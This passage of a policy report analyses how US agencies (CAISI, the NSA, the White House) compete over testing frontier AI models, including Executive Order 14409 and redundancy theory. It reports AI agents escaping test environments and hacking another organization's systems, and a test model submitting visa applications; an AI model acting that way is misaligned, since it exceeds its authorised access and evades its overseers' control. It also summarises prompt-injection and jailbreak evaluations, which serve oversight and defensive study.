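Some of the tests required knowledge that neither the companies nor NIST had. Testing whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, for example, requires advice from people who know how to build one, and they mostly work for governments. In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to bring in such experts. Its members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including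 CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The institute, a civilian unit, chaired the taskforce, and the NSA was at this stage one of its members.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Its work changed less than the new name suggests. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements, and Lutnick told it to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he did not say who would lead the classified ones.

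### What the unit tested

In a common test of cyber ability, a model must break into a practice computer system that has a known weakness and return a hidden piece of text. In December 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published results for o1, an OpenAI model. It solved 18 of 40 such challenges (45 percent), while the best of the earlier models solved 14. It also solved three challenges that no other model in the comparison solved, all involving cryptography. With only 40 challenges, a lead of four suggests that o1 was more capable but is not conclusive.

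Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a challenge each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

One team could therefore report that the model usually fails, and another that it usually succeeds, without either making a mistake. Extra time or better tools can also raise a score, so a reader who sees only the score cannot tell what the model is capable of.

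The unit's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, shows what it could do when it published its methods. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. In one group of tests, it gave AI agents (models that can act on a computer) an ordinary job and planted hostile instructions in the material they had to read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey the planted instructions. In the simulation, some sent phishing e-mails or ran malicious software. In another group, the unit combined plainly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. The DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

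These differences are large, and the unit could measure them without DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download the company's models. But the results were convenient for a department that promotes American business, and Lutnick used them to warn against relying on foreign AI. Publication helped because skeptics could repeat many of the tests.

Tests of American models depended on the companies' cooperation, which sometimes worked well. In 2025 the unit found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said an attacker could have used them to take over systems the agent was using, with a success rate of about 50%. It said it fixed the flaws within one business day. No law required OpenAI to fix them, but it had good reason to.

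By May 2026 the unit had completed more than 40 evaluations. Outsiders can judge the quality of only the few that it published.

### A director and an announcement removed

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The same month, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became the unit's director, and the White House removed him after four days. His past job at a company that the unit tests gave him a conflict of interest, which would have been a legitimate reason not to appoint him. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on an AI policy news site, attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic.

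That antipathy had other causes. Earlier in the year Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove safeguards that stopped the military from using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court later ruled against the designation, but a related case was still pending. Gold notes in the CNN story *‘It feels like early COVID’* that Anthropic was working closely with the White House even while it fought the Pentagon in court.

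On May 5 the unit, now under Chris Fall, announced that it would also get early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. A few days later the announcement disappeared from its website. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. Officials also told the unit to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

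If Gold's sources are right, this is unusually direct evidence that a contest over jurisdiction limited an agency's work. A need to save money would not explain why the White House kept the unit out of meetings, nor would a staff shortage explain the deletion. But the unit kept testing, and two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it was continuing much as before.

The administration had not settled who should do the job instead. That spring, ONCD, the White House cyber office, proposed a center under the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. On May 21 Trump pulled the draft order.

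*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes between the draft and the final order. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other partners. The final order allows up to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. The final order also added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult, which suggests that someone had defended the department's interests but gained little for it.

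### Who decides under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2. Its full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Section 3, which covers testing, puts security officials in charge. (The order calls the Defense Department the Department of War, as the administration does.)

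| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design classified tests of cyber ability | Treasury; the Pentagon through the NSA; Homeland Security through CISA | The White House chief of staff through ONCD; the president's science and technology assistant; Commerce through NIST |
| Make the determination about covered frontier models | The director of the NSA | The national cyber director, the science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and other Pentagon representatives, as appropriate |
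| Design a voluntary framework for access | The same three departments that design the tests | The same officials as for the tests |
| Select partners for early access | Developers together with the government | Nobody named |

The section gives the three departments 60 days, until August 1, to do their work. They must consult Commerce, through NIST, but neither Commerce nor NIST can block anything, which leaves them in a weaker position than the NSA held under the 1989 memorandum on encryption. The section does not mention CAISI, although it allows other agencies to take part "as appropriate".

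The Treasury's role is the least obvious, because it has no record of testing AI models. But banks are attractive targets for hackers, and section 2 of the order also puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The influence of its secretary, Scott Bessent, in the administration's arguments over AI may have mattered more.

Clause (a) requires the three departments to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They must share their assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate. The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Read strictly, this means choosing the threshold. It probably also includes deciding whether a particular model has passed it, since a threshold is of little use until someone applies it.

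The list of those the NSA's director consults on this determination does not include Commerce, NIST or the Treasury. NIST can therefore comment on the design of a test, but it has no guaranteed role in deciding what counts as a dangerous result.

In a June letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) interprets the clause more broadly, as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The text does not support this, because the sentence before the one about the NSA gives the duty to share to the three departments jointly. In practice, the NSA may still make the final decision, because much of the classified material is likely to be its own.

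**Clause (b)** describes the voluntary framework. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) describes this as a review 30 days before full public release. The order places the government's access earlier, since trusted partners might use a model for weeks before the public gets it. The 30 days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be within the framework.

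Clause (c) bars using the section to create a mandatory license or preclearance for releasing models. Even if the NSA decides that a model is dangerous enough to be covered, the order requires no further action, and the developer may decline to share the model and release it immediately.

The order also covers only one kind of danger, hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping people make biological weapons would not be a covered frontier model. Commerce can still test for biological risks, because section 5 leaves agencies' legal powers unchanged. But the order provides no money, and the unit had little of its own.

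Another omission became clearer in July, when OpenAI disclosed that a system of several AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked into another organization's system. Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents, and all of them happened during the companies' own testing. A government review just before a model goes to outside partners could come too late to prevent such an escape, and a test of how well a model can hack does not show whether it will try to hack without being asked.

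### The halt to publication

In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations. The best argument for this is that attackers could use a detailed evaluation of a model's hacking skills to decide which model to use and what for. The order had just classified the government's main cyber tests, and officials might reasonably have worried that CAISI's reports would reveal something about those tests.

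This argument does not justify stopping all publication. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to ONCD and the White House science office on June 26 asking them to let the unit publish "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's cyber expertise and wanted the agency to work with the unit. But he pointed out that published findings help other researchers, and that the unit's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. The unit had published its latest comparison, of DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, on May 1. Anyone could download and test DeepSeek's models, so the general results gave attackers little they could not find out themselves.

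Budd's letter is useful evidence because he supported the order's aims and had no obvious reason to embarrass the president. Members of Congress asked about the halt again in August. In November the unit was still not publishing, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News.

The documented instruction came from the administration, and none of these accounts shows that the NSA asked for it. The halt may have had more to do with the White House wanting to control AI announcements than with rivalry between two agencies. Either way, companies and the public lost the only part of the government's testing they could check.

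### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Around the time of the order, Commerce used its existing powers to impose export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and Fable, the version intended for the public. Officials worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. Export law restricts what foreigners may receive, and any popular online service has foreign users. The White House also asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model only to partners the government approved.

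Anthropic called the action overblown and said it had no basis in the technical facts. OpenAI said the approach was not sustainable. The administration eventually settled both disputes, and the companies released the models widely.

Transformer concludes that the unit's evaluations had little influence, even though it was in the same department that issued the controls, had an agreement with Anthropic, and seems to have tested the model only days before Anthropic took it offline. The article describes a "war of influence" among people close to the president. Among them were Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the venture capitalist and former Trump AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed Commerce to reopen access.

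Commerce had both the testers and the legal authority, so a turf fight between departments does not explain this well. The problem was that nobody had to listen to the testers. Their results may have supported the controls, or the testers may have argued against the controls and lost. Without a published evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was right about the technical facts.

### Thirty people and $15 million

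Reports of the unit's budget differ by half. ABC News gives it as $10 million a year, while Gold says less than $15 million and Transformer about $15 million. Transformer's breakdown reconciles them. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the unit also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology, spread over two years:

$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million a year

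The comparisons with the British AI Security Institute also fit this explanation. ABC News says the American unit has about an eighth of the institute's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer says the British have almost six times as much as the Americans, which implies a little under $90 million. Both comparisons seem to use a similar British figure but different American ones.

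The unit has roughly 30 employees, according to Gold. Its budget works out to about $500,000 a year per employee for pay, computing and everything else. That could be workable for a group that tests a few models at a time, but it is very small compared with what the companies spend on building them. Even with strong White House support, the unit would have needed more money to test every important model thoroughly.

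According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported findings that the companies left out or that were classified. But it had found serious flaws for OpenAI a year earlier, so the lack of any in these reports is worrying.

The unit also lacked stable leadership. Fall resigned after a few months, and the director of NIST took over as acting director. Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick to ask about the lack of a permanent head. The unit seems to have lost its best-known scientist too, Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Transformer listed him as the unit's head of AI safety, but Gold's later story calls him a former adviser. Neither article explains why he left. A researcher who could earn far more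 elsewhere might tolerate a small budget or being unable to publish, but probably not both for long.

### The framework of August and the case for each tester

The administration completed the voluntary framework in August and classified it. Clause (a) of the order calls for classified tests, but clause (b) does not call for a classified framework. Keeping the tests secret has a purpose, because a developer who knew the exact test might train a model to score just below the threshold. But a voluntary framework works better if the developers understand it, and Gold found that people at AI companies were confused about the details, including which kinds of models the government would review. A lawsuit has since challenged the secrecy.

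The NSA wanted access to all models, but the order gives it no right to any, because developers decide which models to submit. The NSA's wish is understandable, because a voluntary program will miss a dangerous model if its developer doesn't submit it.

Some officials want to send all testing through the NSA. It knows real attack methods that it cannot share with a civilian unit, and it can test a model against them. It also has far more people and money than CAISI, and it has experience keeping secrets from foreign intelligence services. It is probably the best-qualified agency in the government for the narrow question of whether a model can break into well-defended computers.

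Much of the industry prefers CAISI, which already has the agreements and the technical staff. Other officials told Gold that CAISI was the only agency properly staffed for the work, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate it. For example, a company's engineers may need to know how a tester got past a safeguard before they can fix it, and many have no security clearance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues that CAISI is essential for risks that only a government can measure, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. CAISI would need the intelligence agencies' help with that test, since its staff would have to know the secrets to recognize a leak.

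The NSA's conflict of interest is more serious with models than it was with ciphers. A model that is good at finding flaws could give the agency new ways into software all over the world, and early access would let the agency look for those flaws before defenders had the same tool. The order allows for limits on how the government may use the models it receives, but leaves others to write those limits. If they are in the classified framework, outsiders do not know how strict they are.

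Commerce has a conflict too, because it promotes the industry whose products CAISI tests. It could be tempted to go easy on American companies, although it was willing to hurt one of them badly with export controls. The Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, quarreled with Anthropic and recently tried to blacklist it, and a company treated that way might hesitate to give the NSA an unreleased model.

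The White House says several departments should share the work because AI affects many industries. Supporters of its flexible approach add that technology is changing too quickly for fixed rules. Both points are reasonable, but neither requires keeping the unit with the most experience out of the meetings.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September the heads of leading AI companies went to the White House and signed a voluntary accord that Trump called "morally binding". Trump also ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

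On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force to coordinate federal AI policy. It answers to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Bessent also serve on it. None of the members named in these accounts comes from the Commerce Department.

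The Force's charter requires it to plan responses to threats from AI while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown so that companies could evaluate new models properly, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Clayton said no American should think this was a good strategy. He may be right about the risk of falling behind China, but he has already taken a side, which makes him an awkward person to commission a neutral study of the dangers.

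The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. As Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the Force asked the president's council of science advisers to write a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". This scope is much broader than that of the June order, and the last subject would include the escapes that OpenAI and others had reported. But a report by advisers can't replace tests, and the announced plan gave no role to CAISSI, which had been testing models for two years.

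Michael was to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

It is unclear what the Force could do to a company that ignored the warning. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. But its members' agencies have their own powers, and Riley writes that the Force will recommend better ways to use existing ones. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that mislead consumers, and Commerce had already used export controls.

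The new reporting system could also repeat the problems of cyber incident reporting. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, its developer might report to Michael's system while the hospital reported to CISA and the health department, and somebody would then have to match the reports.

Clayton was supposed to run the working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who left in November. In the spring, ONCD proposed moving a testing center to the intelligence director, but no center has moved. Still, for the time being the intelligence director chairs the main AI task force and is also due to run ONCD. The NSA must consult ONCD's director about its threshold.

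### Informal reporting to the White House

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at CAISI had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the unit. CAISI formally remains part of the Commerce Department.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. ABC News also reports the opposite view, that working closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and perhaps more money. That is plausible, given how little influence the unit had from inside NIST. Fall's technical meetings counted for less than the opinions of people who could speak to Trump directly.

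The arrangement's informality is the main reason to side with the critics. GAO could at least read the 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA and tell Congress what was wrong with it, but an unwritten arrangement leaves an auditor much less to examine. With publication also stopped, outsiders would have no earlier version of a finding to compare with the one the White House released.

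## What the contests did to expertise, gaps and duplication

In some of these contests, an agency could not use the experts it had or had less reason to hire more, but no contest clearly drove experts out of an agency. Most contests also involved a gap in oversight, though some gaps arose because an agency did not want the work. Companies did most of the duplicated work.

| Contest | Expertise | Gaps | Duplication | Who won | Strongest rival explanation |
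|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption standards, 1972–1994 | NIST stayed dependent on the NSA | No public-key standard for exchanging keys | Companies faced two signature systems | The NSA, although Congress had favored NIST | Cryptographers were scarce, and the White House and FBI wanted wiretaps |
| Random number generator, 2006–2014 | NIST relied on the NSA for elliptic curves | NIST did not act on public warnings | Little | The NSA until 2013, then NIST | Poor committee procedure |
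| Civilian network defense, 2003–2026 | Homeland Security borrowed NSA staff; CISA grew, then lost nearly a third of its people | Nobody noticed SolarWinds for about nine months | EINSTEIN repeated some agencies' commercial tools | Nobody | Political cuts and the limits of signatures |
| Cyber incident reporting | No clear effect | No agency learns of every serious attack | 45 requirements at 22 agencies | CISA on paper, over the FBI's objections | Separate statutes and voluntary reporting |
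| Drones | The FAA kept its experts but needed the Pentagon's laser data | Local police could not stop drones at airports until December 2025 | Several agencies test similar equipment | Mostly the security agencies; the FAA got a joint test | Delay in Congress and operators' errors |
| Autonomous vehicles | NHTSA was slow to build expertise, then lost specialists | Nobody had to assess Uber's testing in Arizona | Some crash investigations | Nobody; NHTSA declined the task | Preference for voluntary guidance |
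| The 5.9 gigahertz band | Both sides kept their experts | Uncertain | None evident | The FCC | The Transportation Department had barely used the spectrum |
| Frontier AI testing, 2023–2026 | CAISI kept testing but stopped publishing | Developers may decline tests, and the order covers only hacking | A new reporting system may repeat others | The NSA and the White House | A small budget and a quarrel with Anthropic |

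The agency with the scarce expertise or the final legal authority usually won. NIST needed the NSA's mathematicians, and the FCC could overrule the Transportation Department's engineers without needing anything from them.

### Why overlap can help

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that removing all overlap would make government less reliable, because no unit could do the job of another that failed. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post about Landau's article, gives the example of a process with 100 steps that each succeed 99 percent of the time. If a single failure ruins the result, the process succeeds only 37 percent of the time.

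Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by adding spares. In Landau's words, it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability".

Suppose a tester misses a certain kind of flaw 30 percent of the time, and the government adds a second, equally good tester whose mistakes are independent of the first one's. The chance that both miss the flaw is

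0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

A third tester would bring this down to 2.7 percent. Each new tester costs about as much as the last and removes 70 percent of the remaining misses.

This depends on the mistakes being independent. Testers who trained together or use the same tools tend to miss the same flaws. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two testers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the testers always miss the same flaws. Then the chance that both miss is

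0.3² + *ρ* × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.09 + 0.21*ρ*

With a correlation of 0.5, both testers miss the flaw 19.5 percent of the time, which halves the benefit of the second tester. That benefit disappears at a correlation of 1, when both miss the flaw 30 percent of the time.

Overlapping network defenses were prone to the same errors. Many agencies ran commercial signature-based detection alongside EINSTEIN, which also relied on signatures, so an attack for which nobody had written a signature would get past both. FireEye found the SolarWinds intrusion without relying on signatures.

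Landau also thought organizations needed overlap to notice mistakes. If an organization had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", he wrote, "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021)). Several cases support him. California's DMV learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, the FAA traced false collision alerts to another department's equipment, and the NTSB explained what was wrong with NHTSA's guidance.

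But a second body helps only if its warning can lead to action by itself. Suppose the two testers each catch 70 percent of flaws, and nobody may act until both agree. If their mistakes are independent, the government acts on

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

or 49 percent of the flaws, which is worse than having one tester. The 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA applied a rule of this kind to standards, since either side could hold one up by withholding its agreement. The opposite rule, under which one warning is enough, has a cost too. If each tester raises a false alarm about 10 percent of harmless products, the two together will raise one about 19 percent of them. The Pentagon's complaint about the FAA was essentially that it was too ready to raise an alarm about lasers.

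Landau returned to the subject in *The Arrogance of Optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988), which describes how Chrysler built an assembly line with no inventory of spare parts, and a strike soon idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. Landau and Chisholm recommend having independent experts look for possible failures, then adding redundancy where a failure would be devastating. They accept a limit to how much reliability is worth paying for. Their argument therefore supports getting a second opinion on a laser near an airport, but offers little support for adding another cyber incident form.

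### When a second agency makes the first one slacken

Officials can choose how hard to work, and they may do less if they expect somebody else to do the job. Landau's arithmetic leaves this out because it treats an agency as a part that fails at a fixed rate. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models the choice as a game. A political principal, such as Congress, decides how many agencies should handle a task. Each agency has its own policy preferences, which may conflict with the principal's, and chooses its policy or level of effort.

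In the model, redundancy can help a principal whose agencies' preferences differ from its own. It helps less if even one agency has preferences similar to the principal's. That agency would probably have done the work alone, and adding others tempts each to leave the work to the rest, so several agencies can do worse than one. Redundancy may also be unnecessary if the principal can threaten to take away an agency's jurisdiction.

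A simplified example shows how two agencies can do worse than one. Suppose a careful tester misses 30 percent of flaws and a careless one misses 60 percent. Each agency wants the government to catch flaws, no matter which agency finds them, but considers careful testing worthwhile only if it lowers the government's overall miss rate by more than 20 percentage points.

- A lone agency works carefully, because this cuts misses from 60 percent to 30 percent.
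- If there is also a careless second agency, careful work by the first cuts joint misses only from 36 percent to 18 percent, so it isn't worth the trouble.
- If the second agency is careful, the first gains even less by being careful too, because joint misses fall only from 18 percent to 9 percent.

Both agencies are therefore careless, and the government misses 36 percent of flaws instead of the 30 percent that one agency would have missed.

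Free riding is hardest to prevent when nobody can tell which agency did the work. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, notes that politicians often see only the joint success or failure of several agencies. The Army may have blurred responsibility in this way when it lent its laser to the border agency. NIST's reliance on the NSA also resembles free riding, but the two agencies had different aims, so NIST especially needed to check the NSA's work.

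Other agencies did not reduce their efforts. Financial regulators each added their own incident reporting rules, and NHTSA and the NTSB both investigated Waymo's failure to stop for school buses. There may have been less free riding because Congress can see which agency issued a rule or conducted an investigation.

Research on guards at nuclear plants raises similar doubts about redundancy. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards could make a site less secure through shared errors, shirking, or overconfidence that leads people to take more risks. A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of these three hypotheses. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* cites some evidence, including interviews with guards, that increased security after September 11, 2001 damaged guards' morale at some American plants. But Bunn points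 out that these arguments don't show that extra guards would be useless, only that the number needs careful thought.

### Overlapping and missing jurisdiction

A statute can give several agencies authority over a subject and still leave part of it uncovered. In *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, Gersen (2013) sorts statutes into four arrangements, by whether authority is exclusive or shared and whether the agencies together cover the whole subject. In his earlier chapter, he calls the uncovered part "underlap".

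The Computer Security Act divided authority with almost no overlap or gaps. NIST set standards for civilian systems, and the NSA was responsible for national security systems. The two agencies then agreed to share authority in a memorandum. Most of the other subjects had both overlaps and gaps. For example, NHTSA and Arizona could both have examined Uber's testing, but neither did. Four departments had powers to stop drones in certain places, but the police who would reach an airport first had none. Adding agencies therefore doesn't reliably close a gap unless the law makes one of them responsible for it.

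Gersen suggests that Congress could use unclear boundaries to encourage agencies to build expertise. Agencies that want more jurisdiction would compete for the disputed area, and Congress could then give exclusive authority to the one that had invested most in expertise. Overlap may also make it harder for an interest group to capture the regulators, since the group would have to influence several agencies.

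The cases give the first idea little support. Congress wanted civilian control, so it gave civilian encryption standards to NIST, which had much less expertise than the NSA. The White House's 2026 order gave no named role to the unit with the most experience of testing AI models. NHTSA did not compete for the task of assessing automated driving. Gersen notes that agencies sometimes refuse power, and gives two other examples. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once insisted that it could not regulate greenhouse gases, and the FDA denied for many years that it had authority over tobacco.

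The Transportation Department lost part of the 5.9 gigahertz band after barely using it for two decades, which resembles the penalty Gersen describes. But the FCC, not Congress, took the spectrum away, and the FCC wanted it for another use.

Clearer boundaries would not have prevented every dispute, because agencies can also get in each other's way while using powers that are clearly their own. Gersen treats this as a problem of coordination. The El Paso dispute was largely of this kind. The disagreement was about whether the border agency could use the laser before the FAA had finished its review. Nobody disputed that the FAA could close the airspace or that the border agency had some power to stop drones.

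### Tools for coordination

Shared authority is very common. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a study of interagency policymaking, cites estimates that the average law delegates authority to almost three executive agencies, and says that agencies start most joint policymaking voluntarily. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, doubt that merging agencies would solve the problem, because congressional committees, agencies and their clients all resist losing their share. They argue for better coordination, which could reduce conflicts while keeping the benefits of competition.

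Their tools include consultation, formal agreements, joint rules and White House supervision. Consultation can be optional or mandatory. A law can also require an agency to respond publicly to another's advice, or to treat that advice as the default position. The strongest version, a concurrence requirement, lets the second agency block the decision.

In these cases, consultation worked badly both when it was too weak and when it was too strong. The FAA could not make the border agency wait, while NIST and the NSA had something close to a concurrence requirement, and disputed standards stalled. A duty to respond publicly looks like the best compromise, because it lets the responsible agency decide but makes bad reasons visible. However, an agency can publish its reasons and still refuse, as NHTSA did in its reply to the NTSB about making safety assessments mandatory.

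Agreements worked better when they gave an agency something it lacked. Homeland Security got skilled people from the NSA in 2010 without giving the NSA a veto, and the 2026 agreement on lasers followed a joint test that gave the FAA evidence it had lacked. Freeman and Rossi also recommend making agreements between agencies more visible, which would help outsiders judge the unreleased laser agreement.

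NHTSA can share work successfully when the subject is familiar. A 2007 Supreme Court decision gave the EPA authority over greenhouse gases from vehicles, which overlapped with NHTSA's authority over fuel economy. The two agencies then wrote a joint rule, which is one of Freeman and Rossi's main examples. This fits Wilson's view of agencies, because fuel economy, unlike judging driving software, was already part of NHTSA's job.

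Freeman and Rossi consider presidential leadership crucial, and Freeman had seen it firsthand while working on energy and climate policy in the Obama White House. The later cases are less encouraging. Rubio's White House meeting may have helped settle the laser dispute, but the White House reportedly kept CAISI out of interagency meetings. Shah (2018) warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that writing coordination into statute can blur executive accountability and insulate agencies from the president, though some insulation might have helped CAISI keep publishing.

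### Patterns and exceptions

Weaker civilian agencies often depended on their rivals for expertise or information. NIST did for decades, Homeland Security did to a lesser extent, and the FAA did when it had to judge a laser that the Pentagon controlled. The competitions for AES and post-quantum encryption are the main exception, because outsiders did much of the checking. An agency can therefore depend less on a rival without matching the rival's staff, provided the material is public and outsiders have a reason to examine it.

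Agencies also commonly had authority without the staff to use it. Congress put NIST in charge of standards that the agency could not evaluate alone, and allowed thousands of police agencies to stop drones when almost none had trained officers. Other agencies had expertise but too little authority to act on it. The NTSB could investigate but not order a recall, and the Transportation Department tested for radio interference, but the FCC was free to discount the results. Giving the weaker agency more legal power would therefore have helped only in some cases.

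Coordinators generally lacked control of money. ONCD could not direct agencies' cyber spending, and the council on incident reporting could recommend a common form but not require it. None of the cases includes a coordinator with power over budgets, so they don't establish that a coordinator needs it. OMB does have that power, and Beckstrom blamed it and his own department for underfunding his center. Budget power might therefore help a coordinator only if whoever holds it wants the agencies to cooperate.

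Rivalry between agencies exposed some errors, but people outside government exposed more of the serious technical ones, and they didn't need permission from the competing agencies to do so. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated the danger in Dual_EC_DRBG, an AT&T researcher found a way around Clipper, and FireEye discovered the SolarWinds breach.

Incident reporting and Uber's testing in Arizona are poor examples of turf fights. Most of the duplicate reports result from separate statutes, and neither NHTSA nor the state wanted the job of assessing Uber.

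### Turf against pay, money and politics

Low federal pay makes it hard for every agency to hire technical experts, but it cannot by itself explain why the NSA had so many cryptographers and NIST so few, because both paid government salaries. Differences in budget and mission explain the gap better, especially since NIST's shortage came before its quarrel with the NSA.

In the 2025 staff cuts, CISA, which had a powerful rival in the NSA, lost nearly a third of its workforce. NHTSA, which had no agency competing for its vehicle safety work, expected to lose 28 percent. The similarity suggests that rivalry was not the main cause of CISA's losses. The comparison is rough because the White House also had a particular grievance against CISA, though that grievance was political too.

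Turf fights explain more about what agencies could see or do. Examples are NIST's dropped key-generation standard, the FAA's unfinished laser review and CAISI's deleted announcement. More money would not obviously have changed any of these outcomes. But the CAISI case involved the president's own staff, so it may be better described as political direction than as a fight between agencies.

Duplication came mainly from Congress and regulators adding rules over many years. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, a study of public-private partnerships in China by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, found that greater redundancy among government bodies went with a greater burden on contractors, though the burden did not rise by the same amount with each increase in redundancy. Chinese contractors are a distant comparison for American banks and pipelines, and the finding does not show whether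 turf fights produced the redundancy.

Researchers agree less about whether overlap makes government more reliable. *Redundancy as a strategy in disaster response systems*, a study of three large wildfires, notes that existing theories contradict each other on whether redundancy strengthens or weakens a response.

Money and jurisdiction may not be separate explanations. Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, models a legislature that sets agencies' jurisdictions and budgets to get the policies it wants. If Congress works this way, an agency with broad authority and little money may be weak because Congress was content for it to be weak. Freeman and Rossi allow for a less deliberate explanation, in which laws pile up over time into an arrangement that nobody would vote for as a whole. Either could explain why Congress gave NIST authority over encryption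 standards but not enough staff to use it.

Political direction seems to best explain the recent loss of staff, and money and mission the older shortages. Turf fights best explain why some agencies could not use the experts or legal authority they had. The NSA was involved in half of these contests, though, and its size and secrecy make it an unusual rival. The fight over the 5.9 gigahertz band suggests that an agency's experts can also lose to a civilian body, even when much of the argument is public.

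## Which bodies could credibly test frontier AI models

A test result is credible when people who did not run the test have good reason to believe it. No American body is currently strong in all five parts of oversight capacity. One body may not have to be, because testing a model involves four jobs that different bodies can do:

1. setting the test, including the score that counts as dangerous
2. running it
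3. deciding what follows, such as a fix or a delay
4. publishing the result

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director sets the threshold for dangerous hacking ability and probably decides which models have crossed it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch the NSA's mistakes. Developers may still release a model whatever the NSA concludes. The order does not require anyone to publish.

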